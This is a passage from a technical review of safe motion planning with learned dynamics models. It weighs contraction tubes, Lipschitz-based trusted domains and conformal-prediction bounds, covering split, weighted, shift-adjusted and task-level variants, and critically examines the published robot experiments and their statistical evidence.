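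A third planner used the full method except that it checked only the planned path for collisions and ignored the width of the tube. The robot followed these plans about as accurately, but hit a barrel in six of 15 runs (40 per cent). This is the most direct test of the tube's practical value, because only the collision check changed. But the sample is small, and repeated runs of one plan tend to have the same outcome. Suppose the six collisions came from only two of the five plans. If checking the tube's width made no difference, both of those plans would still fall in this group, rather than among the eight full-method plans, about 13 per cent of the time.

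### How strong the evidence is

The failure rate could still be sizeable even though no trial had a violation. The car's 50 clean trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below 5.8 per cent, for starts and goals chosen in the same way. The limit is 4.5 per cent for the quadrotor's 65 trials and 26 per cent for the rope's ten. More trials would have been most useful on the rope, because it is the hardest system and the one on which the maximum failed inside the domain.

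The trials also can't confirm the stated confidence in the constants, because all the trials on a given system used the same estimates. For the car and the quadrotor, that confidence is 97.5 per cent for each of five constants, or about 88 per cent for all five together.

An absence of violations does not show that L is high enough either, because a tube can hold even when its error bound is plainly too low. Tubes that used the mean error as the bound held in 44 of 50 car trials. A better test would lower L step by step until violations appear, to show how much of the safety comes from the estimate and how much from the conservatism of the tube formula.

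The choice of tasks also favours the method. Chou and colleagues placed every start and goal in the trusted domain, which is reasonable because they claim nothing for the method outside it, but this leaves open how often tasks that people need done can be completed there. Across the three papers, all co-authored by Chou, every system from 2020 and 2021 was simulated, and the two real robots from 2022 have only six and five state variables.

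Other groups have tested parts of the approach. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines contraction tubes with a different statistical error bound, calibrated on held-out data. In simulations of a three-dimensional system, 96.7 per cent of 245 test trajectories stayed inside their tubes. This supports the use of contraction but not the extreme-value estimate. The paper's guarantee is also weaker, because it allows a chosen share of trajectories to leave their tubes.

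The strongest independent support for the trusted domain comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. They fitted one error bound to all their data on a simulated six-state vehicle and used it for plans that left the region of the data. The resulting tubes contained 42 per cent of the true trajectories with 25 data points, but only 4.5 per cent with 400. The additional points came from the same corridor, so they made the tubes narrower without adding any information about where the plans went.

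## Bounds for plans that leave the data

If a robot's start and goal lie in two well-sampled areas with unsampled ground between them, a planner confined to the trusted domain finds no route. Since 2025, several groups have approached such problems with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to compute a limit that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, but its basic form requires the next error to come from the same distribution as the past ones. Most of the recent work deals with cases where it doesn't.

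### Split conformal prediction

The basic version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Keep N data points out of training. These form the *calibration set*.
2. Choose a *score* that measures how wrong the model is at a point. The model error e will do.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the bound q. If k is larger than N, q is infinite.
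4. At a new point, predict that the true next state lies within q of the model's prediction.

With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest score. The prediction is correct with probability at least 0.9 if the 1,001 scores, including the new one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, and 901 of those ranks put it at or below q. If k = N, q is the largest held-out error, and its guarantee follows from the same rank argument.

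This guarantee, like that one, covers only a single new point, but its probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as new points. For a plan of T steps, researchers usually allow a failure probability of α/T at each step, which keeps the probability of a failure anywhere in the plan at or below α. With α = 0.1 and 15 steps, that is 0.0067 per step, and a finite q requires at least 149 calibration points.

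### Why planning breaks the guarantee

In the running example, with many calibration points from [−1, 1] and α = 0.1, the bound q is about 0.0117, which is the error at a distance of 0.9 from zero. Every state farther out has a larger error. A planner that visits only states at distances between 0.9 and 1 therefore gets zero coverage instead of 90 per cent, although it never leaves the range of the data. At x = 3, the error is more than 24 times the bound.

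The planner selects its points and successive states depend on each other, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. The bound q also affects which points the planner selects, because a planner that keeps a distance of q from obstacles takes a different route when q changes.

### Weighting by distance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, extended the method to data that are not exchangeable. Each calibration score gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the new point gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives normalised weights w̃ᵢ that add up to 1. The new point's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The bound q is the smallest value such that the scores up to q carry at least 1 − α of the weight, and

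P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ·d_TV(Sⁱ, S)

S is the joint distribution of all the scores, and Sⁱ is the same distribution after swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score. The *total variation distance* d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The sum, called the *coverage gap*, is zero for exchangeable data and small if the points with large distances have small weights.

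In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) built a planner called CP-SLS-MPC on this result. It weights each calibration point by ρ raised to the power of the point's distance from the planned state and control. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, closer points count more.

Suppose that 1,000 calibration points all lie at distance 1 from the planned point and that ρ = 0.01. Each has a weight of 0.01, so their combined weight is 10. The new point has a weight of 1, which is 1/11 of the total, or about 0.09. This is just below α = 0.1, so the bound is finite. At distance 2, the calibration points have a combined weight of only 0.1. The new point then has 1/1.1 of the total, or about 0.91, so the bound is infinite. A tube of infinite width would intersect any obstacle, so the planner would have to reject the plan.

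| ρ | Distance to all 1,000 points | Share of the new point | Bound q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 990th smallest score |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.91 | infinite |
| 0.97 | 2 | 0.001 | 901st smallest score |
| 0.97 | 10 | 0.001 | 902nd smallest score |

With ρ = 0.97, the value used for the car experiments, the bound stays finite and hardly grows with distance. All the risk then comes from the coverage gap, which can't be measured outside the data because it depends on the score at a point where nobody has run the system.

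In the running example, the error at x = 3 is far above every error in the calibration set, so the distributions before and after a swap do not overlap and every total variation distance is 1. The gap then equals the total weight of the calibration points, and the guaranteed coverage is the new point's share of the weight minus α. A finite bound requires that share to be at most α, so for any ρ the method gives either an infinite bound or guaranteed coverage of zero.

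To bound the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the score distributions at two points is at most a constant ε times the distance between the points. With every calibration point at distance 2 and ρ near 1, the gap is at most about 4ε, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.0125 or less. Like L in the distance-based bounds, ε must hold in the unsampled region.

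This assumption suits noisy systems better than the deterministic ones in the paper. The weights must be chosen in advance, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes in restating the theorem. Weights that depend on the positions of the calibration points meet this condition only if one treats those positions as fixed. In a deterministic system, the score at a fixed position is a single number, and two distributions concentrated on different numbers have a total variation distance of 1, however close the numbers are. No finite ε can then hold throughout a region where the score varies. The paper's numerical check of the gap formula used randomly generated scores, for which the assumption makes sense.

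### Error shape and tube

For each state and control, a second network predicts a covariance matrix Σ for the model's error, which describes the directions in which the model tends to be most wrong. The score of a calibration error e is √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), so the resulting bound is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The planner can therefore allow more room along the direction of travel than across it.

As the formula is written, the network affects only the ellipsoid's shape. The formula divides every calibration error by the same matrix Σ, the one for the planned point, so doubling Σ shrinks all the scores and q by the same factor and leaves the ellipsoid unchanged. The ellipsoid's size comes from the weighted calibration errors. In the car experiments the weights varied little, since a point at distance 5 counted only 1.6 times as much as one at distance 20. Any growth of the ellipsoid outside the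 data therefore had to come mainly from new measurements, which the robot adds to the calibration set after every step.

The planner uses *system level synthesis* to turn the ellipsoids into a tube. This method calculates how the feedback would carry each one-step error into later states, and optimises the path and the feedback together. The planner then executes the first control, measures the new state and plans again. The formal guarantee weakens with each round because the failure probabilities add up. At 0.0067 per round, they reach 1 after 150 rounds, even with no coverage gap. The quadcopter's model has a time step of 0.05 seconds, so 150 rounds are 7.5 seconds of flight.

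The theory also requires the calibration data to be independent of the states the robot visits. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding measurements from the current run may violate this requirement, but they consider the formula adequate for large calibration sets.

### The car and quadcopter tests

All the tests were simulations. In the hardest car test, the data covered two strips of ground, with the start in one and the goal in the other, so every route crossed a four-metre gap without data. In the gap, the steering pulled the car towards an obstacle and slippage increased its speed. The pull began abruptly at the edge of the data, which violated the theory's assumption that the error changes gradually.

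In ten runs each, a planner with no safety margin failed twice, one with a ball-shaped margin failed once, and the full method, which uses an ellipsoid, never failed. Average prediction error was similar in all three cases, between 0.0192 and 0.0195. The difference was in clearance, as the average closest distance to the obstacle rose from 1.32 metres without a margin to 1.46 metres with the ellipsoid.

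The quadcopter had twelve state variables and had to fly around a sphere with a radius of 0.8 metres. The data stopped 0.2 metres short of the surface, and within that gap the drone experienced a small extra downward acceleration of at most about 0.16 m/s², less than 2 per cent of gravity. The full method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four of ten without a margin. One of its two failures was a numerical problem, not a collision. Each planning step took 222 milliseconds, more than four times the model's time step, so the method was not yet fast enough to run in real time.

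With only ten runs, if the two planners were equally reliable, a difference at least this large in favour of the new one would still occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time for the car and 8 per cent for the quadcopter.

In another car test, the start and goal both lay outside the data, and the calibration set had between 2,250 and 4,250 points. The errors fell outside the ellipsoid at first, then moved back inside as new measurements came in. This happened faster with smaller calibration sets because the bound is a quantile of the errors. With equal weights and a failure probability of 0.0067, the new, larger errors do not raise the bound until they make up about 0.67% of the data, which takes about 15 steps with 2,250 points from the familiar area and 28 with 4,250.

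Avoiding the hole in the data reduced error the most. In a test where the hole was circular, Srinivasan and colleagues penalized distance from the calibration points. The car then took a longer path around the hole, and its average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.0034.

### Staying where the calibration applies

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) again uses a trusted domain, this time for robots that plan from camera images. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the planner works entirely with latent states. In the safety tests, latent states had 10 or 24 entries, including the changes since the last image. The first calibration applies ordinary split conformal prediction to the model's latent errors. The second fits an ellipsoid to the calibration states and sizes it to contain 90 per cent of them, and the planner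 keeps the whole tube inside it.

The robot is guaranteed to stay in its tube for the whole planning horizon with a chosen probability, averaged over calibration sets and new runs. This guarantee requires the errors during execution to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. The ellipsoid makes exchangeability more plausible but does not ensure it, because it restricts the states but not their combinations with controls, and it may include empty space between clusters of data. Nath and colleagues therefore assume exchangeability separately, and support the assumption by calibrating on data that resemble the planned tasks.

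They tested the method on simulated arms. In one task a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and in another two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation:

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes and ellipsoid | 94 | 100 |
| Ellipsoid, no tubes | 31 | 69 |
| Neither | 25 | 78 |

The tubes account for most of the improvement. The ellipsoid alone made little difference, whereas removing the trusted domain caused most of the violations in the 2021 comparison by Chou and colleagues. Perhaps leaving the data offered little advantage in these tasks. There was no version with tubes but without the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid's value in the full method is unknown. For the rope, the accepted failure probability was 0.4, so the formal guarantee of success was at most 60 per cent. No run failed, which suggests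 that the tubes were wider than necessary.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates a limit beyond which a latent state counts as unfamiliar, using whole trajectories as the units of data. Such limits control how often the robot accepts familiar states, but not how often it rejects unfamiliar ones, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar states.

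### Allowing for a shift of limited size

A plan can also change the behaviour that the planner is trying to predict. A pedestrian walks differently in front of a fast car than in front of a slow one, so data collected under the old plan do not describe behaviour under the new one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the plan depends on the safety radius around the predicted pedestrian, and the required radius depends on the plan. Retraining a dynamics model on the planner's own data creates the same circular dependence.

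They start with a radius large enough to be safe and alternate between running the current plan many times, calibrating on those runs, and updating the plan. The new radius is

r_new = q + β·(largest change in the controls)

where q is the calibrated bound under the old plan and β limits how far the other agents' paths can move per unit change in the controls. The size of the change depends in turn on the new radius. If the plan reacts smoothly to the radius, a single constant κ describes the whole loop, and for a shrinking radius the rule becomes

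r_new = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, the first radius was 8 metres and κ was 0.6. The first calibration gave q = 1.31, but the rule reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres, because the drone's new route might make the others behave differently. After five updates the radius was about 1 metre. The published proof that the radius converges assumes κ is below one third, so it does not cover this result.

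The guarantee covers the next plan before anyone has run it. With 95 per cent confidence over the random draw of the calibration data, at least 90 per cent of runs stay within the radius. To get this confidence, the method takes the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the standard 901st. In simulations with a car and a pedestrian, coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target while the radius settled near 0.78. Recalibrating without the β term reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds.

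The drone test is less informative about safety because no version of the method caused a collision, and the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also calibrated each of the five drones separately and used the largest radius, which gives a 90 per cent guarantee for each drone but not for all five at once.

Factors outside the plan can also shift the distribution. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider a car among road users whose behaviour varies with conditions such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce prediction errors for any observed value of such a condition, calibrate on these synthetic errors, and enlarge the bound to allow for a difference of up to r between the synthetic and real distributions. If r is large enough and the planner finds a solution at every step, the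 car avoids collisions throughout a run with the chosen probability.

As they point out, nobody can know r without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions or, if there are none, from data collected under the most similar known conditions. In their simulations, a car passed two moving obstacles in ten environments, five of which had supplied training data for the generative model. Both versions with the extra allowance reached the 90 per cent coverage target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions. Calibrating on synthetic errors alone still led to safety violations when the car planned only once. Four of the five new environments lay between ones in the training data, so the test mostly measured interpolation.

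Both methods assume the robot's own dynamics are known and bound the error in predicting other agents. The same corrections could apply to a learned dynamics model, but then β or r would have to describe physical conditions that the robot has not met.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) deals with the robot's dynamics. It uses calibration data from other environments that look similar, so nobody has to collect data in each new one. This is sensible where appearance indicates the terrain, such as grass or gravel, but it would fail if friction changed without altering the image.

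### Calibrating on whole tasks

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) bounds the error over whole planning problems rather than at individual points. Each problem has a start, a goal, a set of obstacles and a time limit. Its score is the largest distance between the predicted and real paths, over all steps and every plan that the model predicts would solve the problem. The planner then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by q, the calibrated bound on this score.

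If each problem's score is the largest deviation over all possible plans, it accounts for whichever plan the planner selects, so only the problems have to be exchangeable. But nobody can run every possible plan on the real system. The tests used ten plans for each of 100 calibration problems, so a planner could still select one with a larger deviation than any of the ten.

The test used 100 new problems for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a learned model. About 80 per cent of the plans that the planner found reached the goal safely when the target was 30 per cent, and all of them did when it was 90 per cent. Planning without a margin succeeded about 55 per cent of the time on the same problems. The planner found fewer solutions as the target rose, because a larger q leaves less free space.

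Natraj and colleagues stress that the probability is not "a per-task guarantee". If one problem in twenty involves a narrow passage where the model is badly wrong, the robot may fail on all of those problems and still meet a 90 per cent target. The guarantee also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If it finds plans for only half of the problems, up to 20 per cent of those plans could fail at α = 0.1, since all the failures might be in that half.

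The methods differ most in what they assume about unseen conditions:

| Method | What the bound covers | What the probability is over | Assumption about unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | model errors along one plan | calibration data and new errors | errors change gradually with distance |
| Nath and colleagues | latent path during one plan | calibration data and new runs | errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors |
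| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | other agents' paths | runs of the next plan, with stated confidence in the calibration data | others' reactions to a new plan have a known limit |
| Rahaman and colleagues | other agents' paths | calibration data and new runs | the shift is no larger than r |
| Natraj and colleagues | the robot's whole path | calibration problems and new problems | new problems come from the same distribution |

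### Coverage or a worst-case bound

A coverage guarantee allows a share of runs to fail and does not limit the size of the failures. A robot with 90 per cent coverage per run may leave its tube by any distance in about 100 of 1,000 runs, whereas a valid Lipschitz bound holds in all 1,000.

Coverage suits repetitive work under stable conditions where a failure does little harm, such as an arm that sorts parcels. The engineer can calibrate on the same stream of parcels the arm will handle, count the failures and recalibrate when they become more frequent. But split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration runs to guarantee a failure rate of at most one in 10,000.

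A worst-case bound is the better choice when a single error above the bound could injure someone or when a plan crosses a gap in the data, but only if the engineer can justify the bound's limit on how fast the error changes. Physics may supply that limit. Across a gap, a coverage guarantee needs a limit too, this one on the total variation distance between error distributions. That limit has no such physical meaning, so it is much harder to justify.

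If the engineer cannot justify either limit, the robot should enter the gap slowly and with plenty of clearance, because the first errors will probably exceed the bound. In the car test, clearance for one or two bad steps would not have been enough, because the bound needed about 15 to 28 new measurements before it could adjust.
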